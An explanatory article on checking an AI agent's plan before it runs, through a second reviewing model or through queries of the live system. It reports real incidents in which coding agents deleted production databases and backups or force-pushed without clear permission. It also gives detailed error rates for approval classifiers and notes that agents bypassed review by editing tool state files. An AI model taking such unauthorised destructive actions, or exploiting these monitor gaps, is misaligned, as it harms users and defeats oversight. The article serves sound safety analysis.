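# Checking an AI Agent's Plan: Review by a Second Model and Queries of the Live System

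## What is being checked: a plan and the facts it assumes

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools in a loop. Companies use agents to write code, run servers and answer customers. Some of an agent's steps, such as deleting a database, paying an invoice or emailing a client, are hard or impossible to reverse. There are two ways to check such a step before it runs. A second language model can read the proposed step and the record that led up to it, then approve or block the step. Or a program can query the system that the step would change, for instance to find out whether anyone still uses the database. Which mistakes each check can catch depends on the claims in the agent's plan and on where the agent got its information.

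### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude models. A program around the model, called the harness, sends it the user's request and a list of tools, with a description of the inputs each tool takes. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs, for example a database tool and a command to list all databases. The harness runs the command and sends the model the whole exchange again with the output added as text. The model then either requests another call or writes its final answer, which ends the loop.

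*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines the harness by four parts: the loop, the interface to the tools, the management of what text enters and leaves the model's window, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. Both checks belong among the control mechanisms. According to *SkVM* (2026), the agent never interacts with the outside world directly, because the harness dispatches its calls. The harness can therefore hold a call back until a check has finished. For web search and a few other tools, however, Anthropic's own servers run the code, and the developer's program usually receives the call only after it has run.

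Many tool calls only fetch information, such as by listing a folder, reading a table or looking up an order. An external action changes something outside the agent's context, the text the model is working from. Labels on tools give some help in telling the two apart. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting agents to tools, describes four labels, which state whether a tool only reads, whether its changes destroy anything, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool reaches outside parties. A tool without labels is treated as the worst case on all four. The standard treats every label as a hint, because a supplier can mark a tool "read-only" even if it deletes files. A command line can both read and delete, so the harness has to check each call to a tool that general.

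The agent's only information about the system is the text in its context. For a developer's tool, the model receives the description and the results, but never the code. The system state (what is true of the files, databases, accounts or services at a given moment) keeps changing as other people and programs work, but the text already in the context does not. A list of databases fetched at ten o'clock shows only what existed then. Some of the text never came from the live system and may instead be a colleague's notes, the names people once gave to things, or the model's own earlier guesses.

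### The plan to drop orders_copy

Suppose that a user writes to an agent: "The database server is almost out of disk space. Please free some up." The agent starts with read calls. The disk is 94 per cent full. The two largest databases are "orders", at 310 gigabytes, and "orders_copy", at 240. In a folder of team notes the agent finds a line that is fourteen months old: "orders_copy: test copy for the migration, can go afterwards." It proposes a plan:

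1. Drop the database orders_copy, that is, delete it with everything in it.
2. Measure the free disk space again.
3. Tell the user how much space the server has gained.

As its reason the agent gives that orders_copy is an unused test copy.

The note is out of date. Some months after a colleague wrote it, the billing team pointed its invoicing service at orders_copy, and the service now writes new invoices there every night. Nothing the agent has read mentions this.

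*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify what agents do, defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions (a₁, …, aₙ), each tied to the system's state sᵢ just before it runs. The agent's list above includes the actions but not the states. The agent inferred s₁, the server's condition at the moment of the drop, from a name and an old note.

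### Three kinds of claim

Some of the plan's claims are about its logic, namely that the steps follow from one another and lead to the goal. Deleting a 240-gigabyte database should free roughly that much space, and the new measurement is useful only if it comes after the deletion. Dantas and colleagues give the example of a rule that authentication must precede access to data, and warn that a plan can read fluently and still break such a rule. A reader who knows how databases generally work can find these faults without access to this server.

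Whether the user authorised the deletion is a separate question. The user asked for disk space and named no database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes an action that the user authorised from one that is merely related to the user's goal. Dropping orders_copy is related to the goal, but it is doubtful that "free some up" covers deleting a whole database, and a cautious reviewer would want the agent to ask. The evidence of authorisation is mostly in the request, earlier messages and the company's standing rules, but permission can also depend on a fact. If the user had written "delete any test copies that nobody uses", the permission would cover orders_copy only if nobody used it, and a reviewer could not determine that from the request alone.

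The remaining claims are about the system. For the drop to be safe, no service can be reading from or writing to orders_copy, and the database must hold no valuable data that isn't also stored elsewhere. The name must still refer to the database the note's author meant. If the agent is relying on a backup in case of error, the backup must exist and survive the deletion. Facts like these, which must hold for an action to be correct or safe, are called its preconditions.

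Whether the drop is safe depends on the live system. Suppose the agent reads exactly the same words at a second company, but no billing team there ever used orders_copy, so the drop would do no harm. A reviewer that reads only the agent's record receives the same input in both companies, so without information from the server it has no basis for approving the drop in one and blocking it in the other. It may guess well if most old copies with such notes really are unused, or it may block the drop in both companies.

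A careful reader can still see from the text alone that the note is fourteen months old, that it concerns a database whose use may have changed, and that the agent never checked how the database is used. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer services, says that a claim should include its entity, version, time interval, baseline and source.

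The note about orders_copy gives little more than a name. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* also warns that a once-safe procedure can become unsafe after the system changes, and that a coherent explanation does not establish that a change is safe. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives a related example, in which a shopping agent's user wants a keyboard with "clicky" switches. The record has to contain trusted evidence that the product has them, whether or not the agent has mentioned them. A reviewer can therefore often establish from text that nobody has checked a fact, but this does not show whether the fact is true.

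In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live database his users depended on, through a plan much like the invented one. He describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written as alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file listing what it manages. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began to build a duplicate. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old file across for the agent to compare. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, then proposed to have Terraform destroy what Terraform had created.

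That "looked logical" to Grigorev, and he let it run. The step followed from its premise, and he had asked for the duplicates to be deleted, but the file now listed the production system. The command deleted two and a half years of coursework along with the automated snapshots he had counted on as backups, and Amazon's support staff took about a day to restore the data. Fortune (2026) likewise attributes the loss to a setup mistake that caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete.

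*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a short item in the Russian trade press, reports a similar loss in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test environment and destroyed its database, with backups saving only part of the data. Assumptions about recovery can also be wrong. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the start-up PocketOS kept its backups on the same storage volume as the live data, and a single call wiped both.

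### The two checks

A reviewing model reads the user's messages, the proposed call, a set of rules about what to block, and perhaps the earlier calls and their results. It returns a verdict, often with a reason that the harness passes back to the agent. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces it as the standard setting on several paid plans. Given the plan for orders_copy, a reviewing model could flag that the user never mentioned deleting a database, or that the agent relied on an old note. It could discover the invoicing service only if the text it reads mentioned that service.

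A state query is a read-only request to the live system for a fact on which the action depends. A person or program first has to turn "orders_copy is unused" into questions that a database server can answer, such as when the last write took place and which accounts have connected in the past month. The harness sends these questions before the database is dropped and compares the answers with what the plan requires. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this for the files and code modules that a coding agent's commands presuppose. For orders_copy, a record of a write last night would contradict the plan. A query about writes would not reveal a program that only reads from orders_copy, and it cannot establish permission. Even if the server reported no writes for a year, the user would still not have asked for a database to be deleted.

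### Counting the errors

Either check can fail in two directions. A false approval lets through an action that the check should have blocked. A false alarm blocks an action that was fine. Suppose that an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 10 deserve blocking, and that a check produces these verdicts:

| | Actions that deserve blocking | Actions that are fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocks | 8 | 4 (false alarms) | 12 |
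| Check approves | 2 (false approvals) | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall is the share of bad actions that the check catches, here 8 of 10, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of its blocks that are justified, here 8 of 12, or 67 per cent. Anthropic reports the false-negative and false-positive rates. The false-negative rate is the share of bad actions that get through, here 2 of 10, or 20 per cent, and it always equals 100 per cent minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the check blocks, here 4 of 90, or about 4.4 per cent.

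Precision depends heavily on how rare bad actions are. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 should be blocked, a check with the same two error rates still catches 8 of the 10, so recall stays at 80 per cent. But it also blocks 44 of the 990 harmless actions, so only 8 of its 52 blocks are justified and precision falls to 15 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here because a check that approved every action would be 99 per cent accurate without catching any bad ones.

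All of these figures depend on someone knowing which actions should have been blocked. A person can often judge a question of logic or permission by reading the agent's record carefully. To judge the drop of orders_copy, that person would need to know about the invoicing service. If the people who label a test set see only the agent's record, they may well mark the drop as harmless, and a reviewing model that approved it would be scored as correct.

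## What a reviewing model can judge from a plan

The best-documented reviewing model is the one in Claude Code's auto mode, which judges single tool calls. Anthropic has published its rules and error rates and described where it fails, and outside researchers have tested it themselves. In other systems, such as Google's coding agent Jules, a second model criticises the whole plan before the agent starts to carry it out.

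### How auto mode decides

Before auto mode, Claude Code normally asked the user to approve each command and file change. Users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and Anthropic worried that many had stopped paying attention to what they approved. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, makes these approval decisions instead of the user.

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch two kinds of mistake. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a credential it came across. An agent can also honestly misjudge what an action will affect, such as by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. The plan to drop orders_copy is a mistake of this second kind. The classifier should also stop an agent that follows hostile instructions planted in a web page or pursues a goal of its own, though Anthropic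 says it does not currently see the latter in practice.

Most tool calls skip the classifier. Calls that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without review, as do calls that match a narrow rule the user has set, such as one allowing a code formatter. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review because the user can inspect them afterwards through version control. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations outside the project folder. A blanket rule such as "always allow Python" would let almost any command through, so Claude Code suspends such rules while auto mode is on.

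The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code strips out the agent's prose because an agent could write a persuasive but false justification. It also strips out the results of the tool calls because hostile text can enter through them. When Anthropic included the prose and results, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier in the current version also reads the project's file of standing instructions, and Claude Code leaves out read-only lookups.

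The classifier therefore has less information than the agent. If the agent with the full disk were running in auto mode, the classifier would receive the request to free some space and the command to drop orders_copy. It would not receive the colleague's note, so it could not detect that the note was fourteen months old.

Review runs in two stages on the same text. In the first, the classifier answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the call, the second stage asks it to reason before deciding. Calls that pass the first stage run immediately, so the second stage can only lift blocks. This can correct false alarms, but it can also approve calls that the first stage was right to block.

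When the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually has to retry only once. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user was present, the March 2026 version ended the run at that point, while the current version does not run the action but lets the agent keep working.

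### The results of March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' sessions. The second was 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused at the time or someone had flagged later. For the third, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to leak data, such as pushing code to an untrusted repository or hiding a password in a web address.

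| | False alarms, real calls | False approvals, overeager actions | False approvals, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On the real calls, the second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40, but it also raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

Seventeen per cent of 52 actions is about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). Anthropic explains that the set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice. These conditions also limit which actions the set can contain. If an employee had approved dropping orders_copy and the billing team had found the damage a week later, the action might never have been included. *Overeager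 Coding Agents* (2026), which proposes a public test for such behaviour, notes that vendors' self-tests cover one agent on a closed set of cases.

Anthropic called 17 per cent "the honest number". It considered auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for people who read every request carefully.

### Where the misses come from

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a code repository. But it wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. One user had written "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions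 but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Under the current documentation, a user's message counts as consent only if it names the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it leaves out the branch. An approval normally covers only one action. A prohibition such as "don't push" holds until the user lifts it, even for actions that the default rules allow. However, the classifier finds the prohibition by rereading the conversation at every check, so the prohibition can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space.

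A strict test of this kind suits a model that reads text, because the model only has to check whether a name appears in the user's messages. Facts about the system are harder to check. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that identifier or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in order to keep tool results, and the hostile text they may contain, away from the classifier.

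In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the user had not named that job and it could have belonged to someone else. The classifier has no information about who owns the job, so it would block the deletion even if the agent had found the right one. In effect, it checks whether the user gave permission by naming the job, rather than whether the job is the user's. This is sensible as long as the user knows which job is theirs, but it doesn't protect a user who names the wrong one.

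The rule on deleting folders is similar. Agents sometimes write a delete command with a variable in place of the folder's name. If the variable's value doesn't appear in the conversation, the classifier cannot determine what the command would delete, so it blocks the command. The block clears once the agent writes out the full path. The classifier can then identify the folder, but it still cannot determine whether anyone needs the contents.

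Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous or the classifier lacked context about the environment. Anthropic has since begun to give the classifier a few live facts, such as whether a repository holds unsaved work. According to *AuthorityLens* (2026), OpenAI's Codex goes further by letting its reviewer run read-only commands.

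### Harder tests by outside researchers

Independent tests have found both weaknesses. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 server-administration requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, reach or risk of the action was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81 per cent of those it should have blocked.

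Part of this was unrelated to the classifier's judgment, because more than a third of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which skip review. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same result by editing the file where that tool records its state. Of the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, it still missed 70.3 per cent of the bad ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues describe their requests as a different workload and see no contradiction with Anthropic's 17 per cent. That seems right, but it also means that neither figure is a fixed property of auto mode. The rate depends on how often users leave the scope of a request open, as the users in the orders_copy story did.

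*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines facts the text leaves out. One example is "make clean && make", a standard command for removing the files produced by an earlier build and rebuilding the program. What it removes depends on the project's Makefile, a separate file. In one project the command deletes only the build folder, and in another it deletes the source code and its history, so someone who reads only the command cannot tell which will happen.

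Wu and colleagues turned this into a test with 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and the same command, but in one of them the program that the command started would delete or overwrite a protected file. They ran six existing systems on these tasks, most of which judge text alone. One was auto mode, with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier. Depending on the system, harm occurred in 35.3 to 94.1 per cent of the dangerous tasks. Systems that relied on text also tended to treat both tasks in a pair alike, so when they blocked the command in the dangerous task, they usually blocked it in the harmless one too. When the approver instead received a report of what the command had done in a sandbox, harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks, and the approver blocked only 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

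The gap was narrower on a second benchmark of 682 coding tasks, where the researchers had not deliberately hidden the harm inside a program. The six systems allowed harm in 14.8 to 21.2 per cent of these tasks, compared with 6.7 per cent when effects were observed.

### Comparison with human approvers

A reviewing model with these faults may still do better than the person it replaces. For Anthropic's post of August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran.

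The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed, so letting either one block a command would have stopped 943, barely more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

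The result is good evidence that people who face a stream of prompts stop reading them, but weaker evidence about careful reviewers, because the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either side of the comparison. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so a reader could catch them just by paying attention to the text. The test didn't require anyone to find out whether a harmless-looking command would affect a live service.

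Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

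The post also describes a trial in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more context, including the state of the repository and whether outsiders could read it. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic cautions that the 7 per cent applies to these attacks and not to ordinary use, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

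### Critics of whole plans

According to the same post, users reject 3 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but a plan gives a reviewer more to object to than a single command does.

Some faults are visible only across several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. The agent's third step passes every check when judged alone, but the workflow as a whole sends the auditor information the user had ruled out. To catch this, a reviewer would have to connect the pending step with the earlier ones and the original instruction. Auto mode's classifier receives earlier tool calls, which helps, but it does not receive their results, so it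 may be unable to determine what a file about to leave the company contains.

Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent that Google added to Jules in January 2026 to review whole plans. It critiques and refines every plan that no human has to approve, before Jules runs any code. Google reports a 9.5 per cent reduction in task failure rates but gives no sample size, method or definition of failure. The reduction is probably relative, so if Jules had failed on 20 tasks in 100, it would now fail on about 18. The figure suggests that some plans contain faults a second agent can find. It does not directly measure false approvals, because a task can succeed and still delete something that another team needed.

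In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) describe in much more detail a critic for household tasks such as making coffee or setting a table. They took 100 records of people steering a simulated robot, 1,408 actions in all, and marked the unnecessary, contradictory and missing actions by hand. One model, the judge, read the goal and the list of actions and flagged faults. A second model, the planner, revised the list. The two models repeated this until the judge flagged no more faults, for at most five rounds.

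The judge had no further objection to 62 per cent of the sequences after the first round, 89 per cent after the second and 96.5 per cent after the third. A conference poster by Hariharan and colleagues describes these 96.5 per cent as "fixed", which is too strong. The loop ends when the judge has no objections left, but the plan may still contain errors that the judge overlooked. With a judge that never objected to anything, the loop would end in the first round for every plan, even if the plan was wrong.

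The comparison with the human labels is a better measure of correctness. Across all pairings of judge and planner, the judges caught between 62 and 90 per cent of the errors, and between 80 and 100 per cent of their objections were justified. Further rounds helped some judges more than others. GPT o4-mini found 80 per cent of the errors in a single pass and 85 to 90 per cent over repeated rounds. DeepSeek-R1 found 68 per cent in a single pass and 62 to 68 per cent over repeated rounds, though its objections were almost always right. If a judge like that keeps missing the same errors, a plan that started with ten will still have about three when the revisions stop.

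The judges were good at catching local contradictions, such as switching a microwave off before anyone had switched it on, but they tended to miss cases where an object was picked up long before it was used. One judge also raised a false alarm about a robot setting a dinner table. According to the record, the robot picked up a plate, placed it on the table and picked up a plate again. The judge flagged the last action as redundant, but the robot was fetching a second plate. The record used the same word for both plates, and the judge could not see the kitchen.

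### Self-critique and external checkers

A planning puzzle includes all the facts, so only the plan's logic needs checking. In Blocksworld, a classic example, a hand rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Each action has preconditions. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. A program called VAL can go through a plan action by action, checking the preconditions and updating the positions of the blocks, and then confirm that the final arrangement matches the goal. Researchers call a checker like this sound because any plan it accepts solves the puzzle as stated.

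Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared such checkers with a model's criticism of its own answers. They gave GPT-4, then a leading model, 100 problems of each type. The types included the Game of 24, in which four numbers must be combined to make 24, colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, and a version of Blocksworld with misleading names. GPT-4 could revise its answer for up to 15 rounds.

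| Share of problems solved | GPT-4, one attempt | With self-critique | With a sound checker's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36–38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 34–38% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60–87% |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 4% | 0% | 6–10% |

The ranges in the last column reflect how much detail the checker gave about each error. Self-critique helped in Blocksworld and hurt everywhere else. In graph colouring, the main problem was that GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and then produced worse ones. In Blocksworld, it wrongly approved 64 of 345 faulty plans (19 per cent) and often made up claims about whether a precondition held. Stechly and colleagues also found that they could drop the feedback entirely. When they asked GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times and let the checker pick out a correct answer,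 GPT-4 solved 72 per cent of the Blocksworld problems and 44 per cent of the graph colouring problems.

Later models were better at critiquing plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had models from October 2024 go through the plan in order, check each action's preconditions and write down the resulting state. With no outside checker, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 49.8 to 89.3 per cent on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68 to 89.5 per cent. The smaller Gemma 2 did not improve on Blocksworld. On a harder set of delivery problems, Gemini's score rose only from 18.9 to 32.8 per cent.

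A sound checker still did better, but only slightly in Blocksworld when Bohnet and colleagues took a majority vote over five critiques. Voting can correct mistakes that vary between critiques, but not a mistake that every critique takes from the same text. The text of these puzzles contained no such mistakes.

Models from 2025 and 2026 write fewer invalid plans than earlier ones, but they differ widely. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), a validator checked plans for tasks with software tools and allowed one repair. After the repair, 23 per cent of the plans by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, were still invalid, compared with 19 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 4 per cent for GPT-5 mini. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found, over 1,800 checked attempts with four models, that success depended more on the model than on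 the prompting method or the agent's design. A capable model is therefore likely to be a better critic of logic than an elaborate procedure built around a weak one, though neither study tested critics.

A valid plan can still be a poor one. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* attributes much of the models' shortfall on tasks with interdependent steps to plans that passed validation but made unnecessary changes or made changes in the wrong order. Even a sound checker does not check the starting facts it is given. If the description of the database server given to VAL states that no service uses orders_copy, VAL will accept the plan to drop it, whether or not that is true.

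### What review can settle about orders_copy

A reviewing model can judge the logic of a plan well, at least when the plan is short, the rules are explicit and the model is strong. Models are also good at recognizing dangerous actions, but they are too ready to treat a loosely worded request as permission. A rule that the user must name the target helps with this. A reviewer can at most point out that nobody has checked a fact about the state of the system.

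Auto mode's current rules would probably stop the agent from dropping orders_copy. By default, the classifier blocks an agent from deleting a database or other data store unless the agent created it in that session or the user named it. It would also block the deletion at the company where nobody uses orders_copy. The agent would then ask the user, who may remember the database as an old test copy and reply, "Yes, drop orders_copy." That reply can clear the block because it names both the action and the target. Alexey Grigorev was in a similar position when he lost his course database to Terraform. The current rules block Terraform's destroy command by default, but he had looked at the step himself and thought it logical.

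## Why agreement on the same evidence adds little

If one reviewing model can miss the danger in dropping orders_copy, a company could ask three and let the agent go ahead only when all three approve. But the second and third approvals add very little when all three models have read the same text. Three approvals would be much stronger support than one if each reviewer had found out separately whether anyone uses the database.

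### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied groups that vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The simplest version of his theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is greater than one half. It also assumes that the votes are independent, so one voter's error doesn't change the probability that the next voter is wrong. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

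For example, if each voter is right 80 per cent of the time, the probability that at least two of three are right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. With nine voters, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time. The votes behave like tosses of a biased coin, so as more voters are added, the share who are right settles near 80 per cent.

A majority can outvote a mistake only when most voters avoid it in the same case. Keeping the voters apart does not guarantee that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to treat votes as statistically independent just because no voter influences another. Voters who never meet may still have read the same witness report, and if the report is wrong, they will tend to be wrong together. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Independent opinions?* (2013) distinguishes four meanings of "independent opinion", and which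 one applies depends partly on the evidence people perceive in common.

Three reviewing models that run separately and never see one another's verdicts can still make the same mistake if they all rely on the same evidence. They may also share errors because they were trained in similar ways. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that, in one test, unanimous panels of nine models were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

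### Jurors who have the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, start from a puzzle about Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose the wind carries an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and the jurors can't imagine how it got there unless the person was there too. According to the theorem, a large enough jury would almost certainly still acquit, even though each additional juror would be looking at the same hair.

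In Condorcet's model, the fact of guilt or innocence influences each vote directly, as though every juror had investigated the crime alone. Dietrich and List put the evidence in between:

fact → evidence → votes

Whether the defendant is guilty affects what evidence turns up, and the evidence affects how the jurors vote. Given the evidence, the votes are independent of one another and of whether the defendant is guilty. Jurors can still disagree, because one may take a defendant's smile as a sign of innocence and another as a sign of guilt.

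Without that condition, the votes are not independent. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty, and you learn that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. You would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. In Condorcet's model, once you knew the defendant was guilty, the first ten votes would not change your prediction of the eleventh.

Dietrich and List also redefine a competent juror as one who, whatever the evidence, agrees more than half the time with an ideal reader. This ideal reader interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but does not know the truth. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal reader approaches 1. So the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the ideal reader would reach the true answer from the evidence, which is usually below 1.

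Most earlier models of dependent votes, such as those with jurors who follow an opinion leader, kept Condorcet's limit. A larger jury still approached certainty, though more slowly, as long as the votes were not too closely correlated. When jurors share the same evidence, the limit falls below certainty.

For the plan to drop orders_copy, the fact to be judged is whether any service uses the database. The shared evidence is the text that the agent and its reviewers read: the request, the database names, the old note and the proposed command. A harness may give some reviewers only part of that text, as Claude Code does when it withholds tool results from its classifier. Dietrich and List's model also covers this case, because individual jurors may miss parts of the evidence. The limit depends on all the evidence available to the jury as a whole.

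### Why further verdicts leave the probability unchanged

Let U be the claim that orders_copy is in use, e the exact text, and v any set of verdicts from reviewers whose only evidence is that text. P(U | e) is the probability of U given e.

1. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, P(U | e, v) = P(U | e) × P(v | U, e) / P(v | e).
2. The reviewers have no access to the server. Given the text, they are therefore just as likely to return these verdicts if the database is in use as if it is not, so P(v | U, e) = P(v | e).
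3. The fraction in the first step is then 1, which leaves P(U | e, v) = P(U | e).

Someone who fully understood the text should therefore not change their estimate when the verdicts arrive. This holds regardless of how many reviewers there are, how skilled they are, or whether they conferred. The argument depends on its second step, which fails if a reviewer has another source of information about the server.

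Most people who rely on reviewers have not studied the text, however, and for them a verdict is informative because it indicates what the text is like. Their probability is a weighted average:

P(U | v) = sum over all possible texts e of P(U | e) × P(e | v)

Each approval shifts weight towards texts that look safe. But P(U | v) is a weighted average of the probabilities for each text, so no number of approvals can bring it below the probability for the safest-looking text.

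### The numbers for orders_copy

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of databases with a history like that of orders_copy are still in use. The evidence makes the drop look safe to a careful reader in 10 per cent of cases where the database is in use, perhaps because nobody updated an old note, and in 95 per cent of cases where it is no longer in use. Each reviewer approves the drop 95 per cent of the time when the evidence makes it look safe and 5 per cent of the time when it does not.

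A reviewer can approve the drop of a database in use either by reading misleading evidence correctly or by misreading evidence that should have been a warning. The probability of approval is therefore

- 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14 if the database is in use, and
- 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 if it is not.

After one approval, the probability that the database is in use is

(0.05 × 0.14) / (0.05 × 0.14 + 0.95 × 0.905) = 0.007 / 0.86675 = 0.81 per cent.

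For three approvals, the reviewers' probabilities have to be multiplied separately for each kind of evidence, because all three read the same text. All three approve with probability

- 0.10 × 0.95³ + 0.90 × 0.05³ = 0.08585 if the database is in use, and
- 0.95 × 0.95³ + 0.05 × 0.05³ = 0.81451 if it is not.

The probability that it is in use is now

(0.05 × 0.08585) / (0.05 × 0.08585 + 0.95 × 0.81451) = 0.55 per cent.

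Someone who wrongly assumed that the reviewers were independent would cube the figures for a single reviewer, 0.14 and 0.905, and get

(0.05 × 0.14³) / (0.05 × 0.14³ + 0.95 × 0.905³) = 0.02 per cent.

That is about 28 times too low. The same calculation for a million cases looks like this:

| | In use | Not in use | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 50,000 | 950,000 | 5% |
| Evidence looks safe | 5,000 | 902,500 | 0.55% |
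| One reviewer approves | 7,000 | 859,750 | 0.81% |
| Three reviewers approve | 4,293 | 773,787 | 0.55% |
| Ten reviewers approve | 2,994 | 540,360 | 0.55% |
| Three approve, wrongly assuming independence | 137 | 704,157 | 0.02% |

After three approvals, the share in use is practically the same as if we knew the evidence looked safe. Seven more approvals reduce the number of cases in both columns by the same proportion, so the share doesn't change.

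The first reviewer stops 86 per cent of the drops that would hit a database in use. The second stops 34 per cent of those that remain, and the third stops only 7 per cent of those left after that. All three are equally skilled, but the earlier reviewers have already stopped most of the drops whose evidence contained a warning, so the third mostly receives drops whose evidence looks safe. From the fourth reviewer on, each stops about 5 per cent, the same rate at which a reviewer stops harmless drops whose evidence looks safe.

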